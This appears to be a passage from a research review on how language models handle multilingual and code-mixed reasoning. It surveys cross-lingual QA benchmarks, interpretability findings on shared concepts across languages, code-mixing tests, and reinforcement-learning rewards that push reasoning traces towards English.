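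Gemma often reached the right answer without being able to name the actress, especially in Chinese and Arabic. It still seems to have used the linking document, because removing that document's words made the correct answer less likely and adding similar documents as distractors lowered the score. Some of these failures to name her may be spelling problems, since Gemma had to take a name from a document in one language and write it in another language's script. If it identified Shirley Temple but spelled her name differently from the reference, the scoring would count that as a failure.

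### Mismatch with the question and within the evidence

If the question is in French and the documents are in Russian and Arabic, the model has to handle a language mismatch between the question and the documents, and another between the documents themselves. Barati, Ghafouri and Minaei-Bidgoli (2026) distinguish these two mismatches in *XHotpotQA*. They took 7,405 test questions from HotpotQA, one of the collections Meng and colleagues used, and randomly assigned one of 24 languages to each question and, separately, to each paragraph.

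The main conditions would look like this with the Shirley Temple question in French. The scores are for GPT-4o mini, which received only the sentences it needed.

| Film paragraph | Temple paragraph | Mismatch | Number of questions | F1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| French | Russian (or the reverse) | One paragraph differs from the question | 564 | 57.8 |
| Russian | Russian | Both differ from the question but match each other | 312 | 47.3 |
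| Russian | Arabic | Both differ from the question and from each other | 6,515 | 47.5 |

Both paragraphs were in the same language as the question for the remaining 14 questions, too few for a same-language control. The table therefore shows the effect of increasing the mismatch but not the full performance loss from mixing languages.

GPT-4o mini scored about ten points lower when neither paragraph was in the question's language. In those cases, whether the two paragraphs shared a language made almost no difference. The smaller group had only 312 questions, so a difference of a few points could go unnoticed, but combining facts from two languages seems to lower scores less, if at all, than having no evidence in the question's language. Llama 3.1 70B and Qwen2 72B also scored 15.8 and 14.1 points lower, respectively, when all three languages differed than when one paragraph was in the question's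 language.

Barati and colleagues describe the main weakness as composition, meaning combining facts across languages. They base this partly on a second model, which only had to pick out the relevant sentences from about ten paragraphs. Its score fell by just 1.7 points between the same two conditions. But the second model was trained on over 15,000 mixed-language examples, while the three models that answered questions had seen only one example each. It also didn't have to write an answer. Either difference could explain why its score fell less.

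The results do agree with those of Meng and colleagues about the language of the answer document. The three models scored 14 to 22 points higher when the paragraph containing the answer was in the question's language. In a narrower comparison, where exactly one paragraph was in another language, they scored 3.8 to 15.0 points higher when the answer was in the question's language. The groups in this second comparison had fewer than 200 questions each, and only Qwen2's difference was clearly larger than chance would explain.

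Spelling is again a complication because the translations were made separately, so a name might be spelled one way in the Persian question and another in the reference answer. All three models scored lowest on Persian questions (13.2 for Qwen2, compared with 62.3 in English), while the model that only selected sentences did about as well on them as on questions in other languages.

Training on mixed-language questions can remove much of the difficulty. Llama 3.1 8B scored 32.2 with one example and 53.4 after this training, slightly above GPT-4o's 50.8 with one example. A version trained on English questions scored 28.5, so practice with this type of task alone can't explain the improvement.

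### Recall, combination and newer models

The clearest failures of recall were on questions about the invented authors and on StrategyQA without supplied facts, although the scoring probably exaggerates both. The clearest failures to combine facts came when Gemma answered both parts of a question correctly but the full question wrongly, and these were no more common with mixed languages. Errors on the five-language multiple-choice questions could come from poor recall, misreading or avoidance of unfamiliar options. When the document containing the answer is in another language, a low score can come from misreading the document or from failing to write the answer correctly.

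A more direct experiment would ask the same factual questions in French with no fact supplied, with the fact in English, and with the fact in French. If the English fact helped as much as the French one, the original problem would have been recall. If only the French fact helped, the model would be having trouble using English evidence. Lettered multiple-choice options, all in one language, would keep spelling and avoidance from affecting the result.

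Most of the evidence comes from older or smaller models. *XHotpotQA* appeared in 2026, but the models it tested without special training date from 2024. Gemma 3 27B, from 2025, lost 2.8 points when the answer document changed language, much less than the three 8-billion-parameter models did. This is consistent with stronger models being less affected, but one larger model isn't enough to establish a trend.

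Choi, George and colleagues (2026), in *Cross-Lingual Reusability of LLM Pipelines*, tested three more recent models: GPT-5.1, Claude Opus 4.6 and Gemini 3.5 Flash. In one task, the models read two amounts from each of 124 handwritten English cheques, with instructions in five languages. The table shows how often each model got both amounts right.

| Model | English instructions (%) | Largest change with another language |
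|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.1 | 49.2 | +5.6 points (Spanish) |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 83.9 | −7.3 points (Korean) |
| Gemini 3.5 Flash | 96.0 | Scores in all five languages between 95.2% and 97.6% |

The largest change amounts to nine cheques, and results differ far more between models than between languages. However, the task requires little inference, and the answer is a pair of numbers, so a model doesn't have to translate anything it finds.

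Choi and colleagues also gave the models general-knowledge questions in nine languages, with evidence translated into the language of the question. Each model's overall accuracy was between 77% and 80%, and every model did best in English. In a smaller test with 50 questions about company filings, average accuracy across four languages ranged only from 77.1% to 82.9% and was highest in Hindi. These models can evidently use supplied facts well in several languages when the question and evidence are in the same one. The experiments didn't mix languages within the evidence or require recall from memory, so they don't show whether the losses found in older models persist in newer ones.

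## What the network shares between languages

The neuron counts by Hu and colleagues show which parts of a network are active in several languages, but not what those parts contribute to the answer. Other researchers have tried to read a model's intermediate results directly, or to change them and see what happens to the answer.

In the smallest version of Llama 2, the activation for each token is a list of 4,096 numbers. It passes through 32 layers, each of which adds something to it. After the last layer, the model turns the list into a probability for every token that could come next.

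Suppose a prompt in French asks for the Chinese word for *fleur* ("flower"). There are three main hypotheses about what happens in between.

| Hypothesis | What the middle layers hold | What changes if the user requests another answer language |
|---|---|---|
| Internal conversion to English | The English word "flower" | Only the translation out of English |
| Shared concepts | The idea of a flower, in no particular language | Only the final choice of words |
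| Separate processing | A French representation, unrelated to the Chinese one | The model has to carry its result from one system to another, so more can go wrong |

The first two hypotheses are hard to tell apart, but literal conversion to English should tend to lose distinctions English doesn't make, such as the one between *tu* and *vous*. Each hypothesis could also be partly true, in different layers or different models.

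### English words in the middle layers

In *Do Llamas Work in English?*, Wendler, Veselovsky and colleagues (2024) tested Llama 2, whose training text was about 90% English and 0.13% Chinese. In one task, the prompt listed four words in French, German or Russian with their Chinese translations, then a fifth word for the model to translate.

To see what the model had worked out at each layer, they used a technique called the logit lens. It takes the calculation that normally follows the last layer and applies it to the activation $h_j$ at an earlier layer $j$:

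$$p_j = \text{softmax}(U h_j)$$

Here $U$ is the matrix that scores every token in the vocabulary, and softmax turns the scores into probabilities. The Chinese words and their English equivalents were single tokens, so the researchers could measure the probability of each word directly.

In the largest model, which has 80 layers, neither the English word nor the Chinese word was readable in the first 40. The English word was more probable from about layer 41 to layer 70, and the Chinese word overtook it only in the last ten layers. The English word appeared even though neither the word to translate nor the answer was in English.

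Wendler and colleagues interpreted this apparent conversion to English cautiously. In their view, the model works with concepts that lie closer to English than to other languages. The logit lens can only express an activation as tokens, so it would have to show even a language-neutral concept as a word in some language, probably English if the model was trained mostly on English. They also found that much of the activation in the middle layers had no direct bearing on the choice of the next token, so the lens does not show it.

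*The Semantic Hub Hypothesis* (Wu, Yu and colleagues, 2024) goes beyond Llama 2 and the artificial task of translating single words. It uses ordinary text and includes models not trained mainly on English. When Llama 3 was given the beginnings of 1,000 passages from Chinese Wikipedia, its activations from layer 17 until layer 31 were closer to the English translation of the next word than to the Chinese token that actually came next. In Baichuan-2, which was trained mostly on Chinese, the activations for English text went through a stage in which they were closest to Chinese. In BLOOM, whose training data was more balanced, no language clearly dominated the middle layers, and the nearest tokens were mostly symbols with no obvious meaning.

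Across 5,260 English sentences and their professional Chinese translations, all four models tested had more similar activations for a sentence and its translation than for two unrelated sentences, especially in the middle layers. BLOOM is the most informative case because its middle layers represent translations similarly without resembling any particular language. This fits shared concepts better than it fits the model converting text to English.

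*Do Multilingual LLMs Think In English?* (2025) gives English a larger role. It reports that steering vectors, which researchers add to a model's activations to push its output towards a topic, worked better when they came from English text. But it also found that Aya-23-35B, a more multilingual model, relied less on English than Gemma-2-27b did. How much a model relies on English probably depends heavily on its training data.

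### Swapping the parts of a question

Similar activations are only correlational evidence, because a model could represent *fleur* and "flower" alike without using the similarity. A causal test requires changing an activation and checking whether the answer changes.

One such test is activation patching, in which researchers copy an activation from one prompt into the model's run on another. They might copy it from a German-to-Italian prompt about clouds into the French-to-Chinese prompt about flowers. If the model then answers with the Chinese word for "cloud", the activation carried the concept without the language. *Separating Tongue from Thought* (2024) applied patching to translation prompts and reports concept representations that don't depend on language. Wu and colleagues also found that intervening with a model's dominant language predictably affected its output when the input was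 in another language.

To make more detailed swaps, researchers have to break an activation into parts. Single neurons often respond to many unrelated things, so researchers train a second network, such as a sparse autoencoder, to rewrite each activation as a combination of a few features chosen from thousands. Many features have a recognisable meaning, such as "opposites" or "text in French".

Researchers have used features of this kind to study how Claude 3.5 Haiku, an Anthropic model, gives the opposite of "small" in English, French and Chinese. Replacing the features for "opposite" with those for "synonym" made the model give a synonym instead. Replacing the features for "small" with those for "hot" made it give the opposite of "hot". In both cases the new features came from English prompts, but the answer stayed in the language of the original prompt. Replacing the language features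 changed the language of the answer but not its meaning.

This is strong evidence that the network shares concepts between languages and selects the output language separately, at least on very simple prompts. English still had a privileged position, because the shared features for "large" were often more directly connected to the English word than to its French or Chinese equivalents. To make the network produce a synonym instead of an opposite, the researchers had to set the swapped-in features to several times their usual level, so the features they identified may be only part of the mechanism.

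### Removing language and restoring it later

If language and reasoning are separable, a model might reason better with less information about language in its middle layers. Zhao, Guo and colleagues (2025), in *When Less Language is More*, tested this on ten open models. They averaged each model's activations over 7,500 maths problems in each language and found the directions in which the averages differed. They then changed the activations along those directions:

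$$h' = h - \lambda M M^\top h$$

The columns of $M$ are the language directions, and $\lambda$ controls how much of the language component to remove. In the middle layers $\lambda$ was between 0 and 0.4, and in later layers it was between −0.4 and 0, which strengthens the component instead. At the strongest settings, a component of size 10 would shrink to 6 in the middle layers or grow to 14 in the later ones.

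The table shows results on MGSM for four of the models, averaged over eleven languages including English.

| Model | Accuracy before (%) | Accuracy after (%) | Output in the question's language before (%) | Output in the question's language after (%) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-7B | 69.8 | 70.8 | 79.8 | 84.4 |
| Qwen3-8B | 84.2 | 85.4 | 27.2 | 27.3 |
| R1-Distill-Llama-8B | 44.7 | 48.2 | 84.4 | 84.4 |
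| QwQ-32B | 83.3 | 84.6 | 56.4 | 60.5 |

Average accuracy rose by 0.5 to 3.5 points in all ten models. The gains were often larger on other tasks. For example, Qwen2.5-7B improved from 68.1% to 74.0% on XWinograd, a test of commonsense reasoning.

When Zhao and colleagues removed language information from the later layers, the models became much less likely to reason and answer in the user's language. As they removed more of it, Qwen2.5-7B drifted into English.

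These results are causal, but it's less clear that they show reasoning carrying over from English. R1-Distill-Llama-8B gained 5.6 percentage points on English questions and only 3.2 on Swahili ones, although English should have had the least to gain from better transfer. The paper's Swahili gains of more than 10% for several models are relative, and the largest on MGSM was 3.2 percentage points, or eight problems out of 250.

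The researchers also searched for the strengths that gave the best results, and the range included zero. If they searched on the test questions, small gains would be likely by chance. They got better evidence by varying the strength in both directions on three models. Accuracy tended to rise as they removed more of the language component and to fall as they added to it, most steeply in QwQ-32B.

In *Unlocking Multilingual Reasoning Capabilities of LLMs and LVLMs via Representation Engineering*, Li, Feng and colleagues (2025) had models solve 100 problems in English and in another language, and averaged the difference between the activations. Adding this difference in a middle layer moves the model's activations towards English. A few layers later, a second shift moves them back towards the user's language. The researchers calculated the second shift by comparing an instruction to answer in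 the user's language with an instruction to answer in English.

The table shows Qwen2.5-7B's accuracy on MGSM, with the share of responses in the expected language in the last column.

| Method | Chinese | Japanese | Thai | Swahili | Expected language (%) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| No shift | 78.4 | 65.2 | 71.6 | 12.4 | 84.7 |
| First shift only | 83.2 | 73.7 | 75.2 | 19.2 | 26.2 |
| Both shifts | 81.6 | 71.2 | 74.8 | 17.2 | 92.7 |

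The first shift improved accuracy but made the model answer mostly in English. The second restored the original answer language and kept most of the accuracy gain, so accuracy and answer language can be controlled fairly independently. This suggests that a model could reason in an English-like state and still answer in the language the user requested.

Neither method shows whether the middle layers hold English or shared concepts. When Zhao and colleagues removed the differences between languages, the activations for other languages moved towards the English ones, much as they do when researchers add an English shift. An English-like state and a language-neutral state biased towards English would look nearly the same in both experiments.

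The effect of an English shift also depends on the layer. Li and colleagues found that pushing Qwen2.5-7B's early layers *away* from English raised Swahili accuracy to 19.2% and Thai to 76.4%. They argue that a pull towards English distorts the model's reading of the question, which would fit a language-specific input stage followed by shared processing. But in Qwen2.5-VL-7B, a related model that also processes images, the same change lowered accuracy on picture-based maths problems in every language they tested. They suggest that training on mostly English image captions made that model depend more on English.

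### Similar features that aren't interchangeable

Bogdanov and Huang (2026), in *Discovering Cross-Language Reasoning Invariance in LLMs with Geometry-Invariant Sparse Autoencoders*, tested whether features active in two languages have the same function in both. They had five small models solve MGSM problems in English, German, French, Spanish, Russian and Chinese, and trained sparse autoencoders on the activations from the reasoning traces. Each autoencoder represented an activation with 128 features out of 8,192 or more. The table shows how many of those 128 features two languages shared when a model solved the same problem in each.

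| Model | Features active in both languages, range across layers (%) |
|---|---|
| Gemma 3 4B | 87–96 |
| Qwen3-1.7B | 11–62 |
| Qwen3-4B | 13–51 |
| Phi-3-mini | 1–17 |
| Llama 3.2 3B | 4–6 |

Models of similar size differ greatly in how much they share between languages, so a result about one family may not apply to another. Llama's low figure seems to be evidence of separate processing, but Wu and colleagues found similar activations for translations in a larger Llama 3 model. Some of this conflict may come from the different measures, since two activations can be close overall even if the autoencoder represents them with different features.

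In the causal test, the researchers replaced the values of features active in both languages, for example swapping the values in a German trace for those from the French trace of the same problem. If the features were interchangeable, the swap should hardly change the model's next-token predictions. In Gemma, it changed the most likely next token in 18% to 63% of cases, depending on the layer. In Llama, the range was 9% to 18%. The comparison between the models is uneven because a swap replaces over a hundred features in Gemma and only five to eight in Llama. Still, the values of a shared feature evidently aren't always interchangeable between languages.

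The high overlap in Gemma may also have little to do with the particular problem, because about 90% of its features were shared even between different problems. In one check, inserting values from a different problem caused no more disruption than inserting values from the same problem in another language. In most of the other checks, across all five models, values from the same problem caused less disruption, so some shared features carry information about the problem.

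Bogdanov and Huang then trained a second kind of autoencoder to produce similar features for the same problem in different languages. This raised the similarity score at nearly every layer, but swaps became less disruptive per shared feature at only 39 of the 78 layers tested, including all 25 Qwen layers and none of the 16 Gemma layers. A higher similarity score is therefore a poor guide to whether a model uses the same computation for two languages.

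The most consistently shared features responded to how a solution is laid out, such as the punctuation at the end of a sentence or the phrase that introduces an answer. Sharing these features wouldn't be enough to transfer the mathematics. The study also covered only six high-resource languages and kept only problems that a model solved in all of them, so it has little bearing on why models fail in Swahili.

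### Why sharing doesn't make accuracy equal

Shared middle layers can only process the output of the earlier layers, so sharing arithmetic between Korean and English can't help a model that has misread the question, as in the candle problem.

This may be why changes to the middle layers help so little in Swahili. Even with Zhao and colleagues' method, Qwen2.5-7B solved only 20.0% of the Swahili problems, compared with 92.8% of the English ones. Kang and colleagues found that an English translation helped Qwen3-4B far more. The models differ, but unlike an activation shift, a translation supplies meaning that the model may have failed to extract from the Swahili.

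Writing can fail as well, because a model with the right concept still has to find words for it. In a long reasoning trace, it has to do this at every step, since each token it writes becomes part of the input for the next. A model could share its arithmetic across languages and still get stuck partway through a Swahili trace, as Qwen3-4B did when it repeated that nine eggs were left. To test this, researchers could insert activations from a correct English trace at the point where the Swahili one starts to repeat itself. If the model kept repeating the sentence, the problem would probably be writing Swahili. If it went on to multiply by seven, it had more likely been missing the next reasoning step.

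## Questions that mix languages within a sentence

Most of the experiments so far used a single language in each sentence, but many bilingual people mix languages within a sentence. Someone in Delhi, for example, may put English nouns into a Hindi sentence and type all of it in Latin letters. Natural questions of this kind rarely come with verified answers, so researchers usually take an existing benchmark and mix the languages themselves. The interpretation of a wrong answer depends a good deal on how they do this.

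### Ways of making a mixed question

The table shows what the main methods might do to an English question when the other language is French.

| Method | Question |
|---|---|
| None | In which year did the museum rebrand and move to the old station? |
| Replace the nouns | In which année did the musée rebrand and move to the old gare? |
| Replace about a fifth of the words at random | In which year did le museum rebrand et move to the ancienne station? |
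| Let a language model mix freely | En quelle année le musée a fait un rebranding and moved to the old station? |
| Require English grammar | In which année did the musée rebrand and move to the ancienne gare? |
| Require French grammar | En quelle année le musée a fait un rebranding et a déménagé dans l'ancienne gare ? |

In *Lost in the Mix*, Mohamed, Zhang and colleagues (2025) used noun replacement and random replacement. Claude 3.5 Sonnet marked the places to switch, then filled them with words from a parallel translation. For noun replacement, it could switch only where the result respected the grammar of both languages. For CodeMixQA, Winata and colleagues gave OpenAI's GPT-5.2 four instructions. One was to switch up to half of the text at random, another was to mix the languages naturally, and the other two were to mix them naturally using the grammar of a particular language. GPT-5.2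 didn't always comply. One question it wrote under the English-grammar instruction begins *Sur quelle U.S. TV station*, which follows French grammar.

Natural and artificial mixing test different things. According to the native speakers who reviewed the French questions in CodeMixQA, people usually insert one English expression into a French sentence or switch between two parts that could stand alone. GPT-5.2 often switched only an article or preposition, which people rarely do. A model that fails on *le museum rebrand et move* is sensitive to disrupted text, as it might be to typing errors, but it could still understand a bilingual user well.

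Artificial mixing can also damage a question so badly that a wrong answer isn't the model's fault. Smădu, Buhnila and colleagues (2026), in *Benchmarking Large Language Models for Detecting Satirical Code-Mixed Sentences*, had annotators check 715 Romanian sentences mixed with four other languages. The annotators kept fewer than a fifth of the sentences with randomly replaced words, but over 60% of those that a language model had mixed and a similar share of those in which software had switched a whole grammatical unit. Most of the rejected sentences had implausible switches, but 27% had lost some or all of their meaning.

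### Foreign words in English, and English words elsewhere

Mohamed and colleagues tested eight open models on three benchmarks: Belebele (reading comprehension), MMLU, and XNLI (judging whether one sentence follows from another). They mixed English with one other language at a time (Arabic, German, French or Chinese). In MMLU they mixed languages only in the questions, not the answer options, which avoids the odd-option-out problem in Chua and colleagues' experiment. The table gives average accuracy, weighted by benchmark size, with the range across the four languages.

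| Model | English (%) | Nouns replaced (%) | Random words replaced (%) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1 8B | 59 | 48–52 | 50–54 |
| Llama 3.1 70B | 70 | 66–67 | 67–68 |
| Mistral 7B | 57 | 47–52 | 49–53 |
| Qwen2.5 72B | 69 | 65–66 | 66 |

The larger models lost much less. Mohamed and colleagues had expected random replacement to do more harm than noun replacement, because it ignores grammar, but random replacement led to lower scores in only 3 of the 32 combinations of model and language. Grammar could still matter, because nouns carry much of the meaning of a question, while a random fifth of the words will include articles and prepositions that a reader can easily guess. Isolating the effect of grammar would require replacing equally important words in both versions.

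They also tried the reverse, putting English nouns into questions in the other four languages. This usually helped, most of all when the model was weak in the matrix language. Mistral 7B's accuracy on Arabic questions rose from 35% to 48%. Accuracy fell only for Qwen2.5 7B in Chinese, by one point. The table combines both directions.

| Model and other language | All English (%) | English with foreign nouns (%) | Other language with English nouns (%) | All in the other language (%) |
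|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1 8B, Arabic | 59 | 48 | 44 | 38 |
| Llama 3.1 8B, French | 59 | 52 | 52 | 50 |
| Llama 3.1 70B, Arabic | 70 | 66 | 66 | 61 |
| Qwen2.5 72B, French | 69 | 65 | 68 | 68 |

With Arabic, Llama's accuracy falls as the amount of English falls, as we would expect from a model that is better at English. Better English can't explain the last row, where Qwen2.5 72B scored 68% on French questions and 69% on English ones, but 65% on English questions with French nouns. The switching itself may have lowered the score, or Claude may have made some of the questions harder or wrong when it replaced the nouns.

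One simple remedy is to tell the model that the input mixes languages. This raised Qwen2.5 72B's accuracy to between 70% and 72%, above its 69% on ordinary English. But the English questions came without the added instruction, so part of the gain may be unrelated to mixing. The same instruction lowered the Llama models' accuracy. With Chinese nouns, Llama 3.1 70B dropped from 67% to 50%. The new prompt format seems a more likely cause of such a large drop than the nouns, since the model had scored 67% with the same nouns before the instruction was added.

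Mohamed and colleagues fine-tuned only Llama 3.1 8B, training it further on about 14,600 exercises in which it had to write a mixed sentence from an English one and its translation. Its accuracy then rose by three points on questions with French nouns and by four on those with Arabic nouns, where it had earlier fallen by eleven. Prompting had lowered the same model's accuracy by four to seven points, so fine-tuning was clearly the better remedy for this model, although it recovered less than half of the loss.

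### Factual questions in sixteen variants

CodeMixQA begins with 1,000 difficult factual questions from an English benchmark, SimpleQA Verified. Winata and colleagues mixed each question separately with twelve languages, from Spanish to Toba Batak, a language of Sumatra. They also wrote the Bengali, Hindi, Marathi and Urdu versions in Latin letters, which makes sixteen variants. They produced each variant in four ways of mixing, for a total of 64,000 questions.

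The table shows five of the eleven models they tested, with the mixed scores averaged over all the variants. These F1 scores are based on a judge model marking each answer as correct, incorrect or not attempted, unlike the word-overlap score that Meng and colleagues used.

| Model | English | Mixed | Loss in points | Relative loss |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4.1 | 40.10 | 36.83 | 3.27 | 8% |
| GPT-OSS 120B | 28.30 | 22.23 | 6.07 | 21% |
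| Qwen3 30B | 23.70 | 20.84 | 2.86 | 12% |
| Llama 3.3 70B | 19.50 | 17.21 | 2.29 | 12% |
| Qwen3 4B | 8.40 | 8.38 | 0.02 | 0% |

Winata and colleagues report an average relative degradation of about 11%, or a little over two points in absolute terms. Qwen3 4B answered so few questions correctly to begin with that its tiny loss is not evidence of robustness. GPT-4.1 and GPT-OSS 120B both scored high enough for a meaningful comparison, and GPT-OSS lost nearly twice as many points from a lower starting score. The two models differ in too many ways to identify the cause.

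The questions test recall of obscure facts, so a lower score doesn't necessarily show a failure of reasoning. A model may misread the question or fail to connect a respelled name with what it learned in English. Winata and colleagues looked for reasoning errors by having GPT-OSS 120B classify faults in Qwen3 30B's traces, which were all in English. Mixed questions led to more faults, most often unsupported claims. But a model that can't recall a fact will often make an unsupported claim about it, so the classification doesn't separate recall from reasoning. The fault counts also track accuracy poorly. GPT-OSS 120B found fewer faults when the Indian languages were in Latin letters, yet Qwen3 30B's score on those questions was lower in Bengali, Marathi and Urdu and unchanged in Hindi.

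Some of the loss comes from faulty rewrites. GPT-5.2 sometimes answered a question instead of rewriting it, and one Urdu "question" is a refusal to answer. Native speakers rated 100 questions per language from 1 to 5 for how well they kept the original meaning, and the Toba Batak questions averaged below 3. But faulty rewrites can't explain all of the loss, because GPT-4.1's score still fell four points on the Korean questions, which were rated almost 5.

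### Grammar, script and density

The native speakers also rated how natural the questions sounded. The table sets the ratings beside the average score of the eleven models.

| Method | Naturalness (1–5) | Meaning kept (1–5) | Average model score |
|---|---|---|---|
| Random switching | 3.53 | 4.27 | 14.51 |
| Natural-sounding mixing | 3.68 | 4.22 | 14.58 |
| English grammar | 2.99 | 3.98 | 14.94 |
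| Other language's grammar | 3.88 | 4.45 | 14.42 |

People preferred questions that used the other language's grammar, but the models did slightly better on questions with English grammar, even though those preserved the meaning least well. A benchmark built from English-grammar questions may make models look better at understanding bilingual users than they are. However, the average difference is only half a point, and Llama 3.3 70B showed the opposite pattern. Most languages had just one or two raters, so the ratings are more reliable for comparing methods than languages.

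Models did better on more densely mixed questions, perhaps because those questions contained more English. The index doesn't show which language dominates a sentence. A Japanese sentence with a single English word has a low value, and adding more English raises it. The table shows the results for GPT-OSS 120B on questions in their original scripts.

| Other language | Index, English grammar | Index, other grammar | Score, English grammar | Score, other grammar |
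|---|---|---|---|---|
| Japanese | 0.63 | 0.20 | 28.5 | 17.9 |
| Korean | 0.60 | 0.25 | 26.3 | 20.1 |
| Marathi | 0.67 | 0.72 | 26.0 | 21.3 |
| Urdu | 0.61 | 0.68 | 22.9 | 19.2 |
| Hindi | 0.35 | 0.54 | 23.3 | 25.3 |

On Japanese questions with English grammar, the model did as well as on the unmixed English ones (28.3). These questions were also three times as dense as the ones with Japanese grammar, so either the grammar or the density could explain the result. In Marathi and Urdu, the English-grammar questions were slightly less dense and the model still scored higher on them, which counts against density as the cause. The Hindi result goes the other way, but a difference of two points could be chance. A better experiment would keep French grammar throughout and replace one, three or five words of the same question. Its result would apply only to the question, since Lin and Jurgens found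 no significant effect of density within reasoning traces.

The effect of script is just as hard to isolate. GPT-4.1's scores on the four Indian languages changed by less than a point when the questions were in Latin letters, while GPT-OSS 20B's fell from 19.2 to 11.7 in Marathi and rose slightly in Urdu. Hindi speakers often write mixed text in Latin letters, so those versions are closer to real use. But romanised spelling isn't standardised, and GPT-5.2 sometimes respelled English words to match their local pronunciation, turning "surgeon" into *sarjon*. A model may fail such a question because it doesn't recognise the word, even if it can read the script. In a separate test on MMLU, Mohamed and colleagues found no general penalty for other scripts. Llama 3.1 70B scored 77% in English, 72% with a mixture of Arabic and Chinese nouns, and 70% with French and German ones.

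### Satire in mixed Romanian

Smădu and colleagues used a task that doesn't require recalling a particular fact. The model has to decide whether a sentence from a Romanian news site is satirical or factual. They made over 600,000 mixed versions from 13,873 sentences, adding English, German, French and Italian but always keeping Romanian as the matrix language. They either replaced half the words at random, key phrases or a grammatical unit, or used Gemma 3 27B to mix the languages.

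Each cell of the next table gives two macro-F1 scores, the first for Romanian sentences and the second for mixed ones. Macro-F1 gives the satirical and factual classes equal weight. The fine-tuned models were trained on Romanian sentences for the first score and on mixed ones for the second.

| Model | Direct answer | Step-by-step reasoning | After fine-tuning |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma 3 27B | 49.9 / 37.0 | 53.2 / 41.3 | 74.3 / 75.4 |
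| Gemma 4 31B | 70.2 / 68.1 | 69.4 / 66.5 | 78.3 / 77.5 |
| RoLlama 3.1 8B | 61.6 / 52.6 | 50.4 / 45.9 | 73.3 / 73.4 |
| RoMistral 7B | 41.2 / 36.8 | 49.6 / 48.3 | 72.5 / 74.6 |
| GPT-4.1 mini | 63.3 / 56.0 | 68.0 / 61.9 | – |
| GPT-5 mini | 71.3 / 69.5 | – | – |

Newer models lost only about two points. Among the older ones, much of the loss came from labeling factual sentences as satirical. With random replacement, Gemma 3 27B mislabeled 97.9% of factual sentences this way, compared with 76.3% in plain Romanian. It may have treated the strange wording as a sign of satire. The prompts for mixed sentences also mentioned the mixing, which could have made this error more likely.

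Step-by-step reasoning raised the scores of several weaker models on mixed sentences, but it tended to raise their scores on Romanian too, so the gap often remained. Gemma 3 27B scored 11.9 points lower on mixed sentences than on Romanian with the reasoning, and 12.9 points lower without it. RoLlama, a Romanian version of Llama, got worse because it began to treat everyday colloquial phrases as satire.

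Fine-tuning largely removed the gap, but it also taught the models the task itself, as their large gains on plain Romanian show. The mixed training set was also much larger, with about 479,000 sentences compared with 9,800 in the Romanian one. Testing the Romanian-trained models on mixed sentences would show whether they needed training on mixed sentences.

Random replacement lowered scores the most, by nine points on average, while switching a whole grammatical unit usually lowered them by less than three. Random replacement also produced the densest mixing, with about 39% of words outside the main language in the mixtures with English, compared with 16% to 19% for the other methods. Denser mixing went with lower scores here, the opposite of the CodeMixQA finding, probably because the extra switches added more badly placed foreign words.

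To test more natural mixing, Smădu and colleagues used the 391 sentences that their annotators had kept. GPT-5 mini scored 59.6% on these, ten points lower than on the full mixed set. The kept sentences come from only 50 originals, which happen to be hard. That is a simpler explanation for the drop than the researchers' own, which is that the stronger models overreact to patterns in the synthetic text. GPT-5 mini scored 60.1% on those 50 originals in plain Romanian, so mixing lowered its score by only half a point. GPT-6 Astra, a newer OpenAI model, scored 58.3% on the kept sentences and GPT-5 scored 61.1%. Without these two models' scores on the unmixed originals, we can't tell how much of their difficulty came from the mixing and how much from the satire.

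## Language switching that models do on their own while reasoning

Researchers chose where to mix the languages in CodeMixQA and the Romanian satire test, but models also switch languages unprompted in their reasoning traces. Much of this switching seems to come from training that rewards correct answers regardless of the language of the reasoning.

### DeepSeek's reward for staying in one language

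*DeepSeek-R1* (2025) reports that a model called DeepSeek-R1-Zero sometimes mixed English and Chinese in its reasoning. The Chinese company DeepSeek had trained the model with reinforcement learning on maths, coding and logic problems. It rewarded the model for correct answers and for following a set format, but otherwise let the reasoning take any form. The model's accuracy on AIME 2024, a difficult American maths competition, rose from 15.6% to 77.9%, but its reasoning was hard to read.

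For its next model, DeepSeek-R1, the company added a reward for language consistency:

$$R_{\text{language}} = \frac{\text{words in the target language}}{\text{all words in the trace}}$$

On a Chinese question, a trace with 80 Chinese words out of 100 would earn a reward of 0.8. DeepSeek reports that the reward slightly lowered performance, but it kept the reward because people find traces that stay in one language easier to read.

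Adding the accuracy and language rewards together can weaken the incentive to be right. If each is worth at most 1, a correct trace entirely in English scores 1 + 0 = 1 on a Chinese question, and a wrong trace entirely in Chinese scores 0 + 1 = 1. A correct trace entirely in Chinese scores 2, so the model should still learn to write one where it can. But on problems it can solve only in English, training no longer favours the correct trace over a wrong one in Chinese.

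### How rewards for accuracy can favour English

Park and colleagues (2025), in *When Verifiable Rewards Switch the Language*, measured how far models drifted from the language of the question, which DeepSeek did not do for its own models. They translated the GSM8K training problems into Chinese, Japanese, Korean, Thai and Ukrainian and trained three small models on them, rewarding only correct answers.

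They used the same reinforcement-learning method as DeepSeek. It compares the reward $r_i$ of each attempt at a question with the rewards of all the attempts:

$$A_i = \frac{r_i - \text{mean}(r)}{\text{std}(r)}$$

Training makes attempts with a positive $A_i$ more likely and those with a negative one less likely. Suppose a model attempts a Ukrainian problem 16 times. It reasons in Ukrainian in 12 attempts, 4 of them correct, and drifts into English in the other 4, all of them correct. The mean reward is 8/16 = 0.5 and the standard deviation is also 0.5, so $A_i$ is +1 for each correct attempt and −1 for each wrong one. It averages +1 for the English attempts and −0.33 for the Ukrainian ones. The model therefore learns to use more English, even though the reward doesn't depend on language.

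The table gives results on translated GSM8K test problems.

| Model and language | Accuracy before (%) | Accuracy after (%) | Words in the question's language before (%) | Words in the question's language after (%) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| OLMo 2 1B, Korean | 6.6 | 46.5 | 93.7 | 14.3 |
| Llama 3.2 3B, Korean | 46.8 | 61.3 | 90.5 | 82.4 |
| Llama 3.2 3B, Ukrainian | 53.8 | 70.9 | 82.9 | 0.3 |
| Llama 3.2 3B, Thai | 58.3 | 74.6 | 94.2 | 84.1 |
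| Qwen2.5 1.5B, Ukrainian | 34.8 | 39.7 | 98.8 | 99.3 |
| Qwen2.5 1.5B, Thai | 36.6 | 68.3 | 87.2 | 8.3 |

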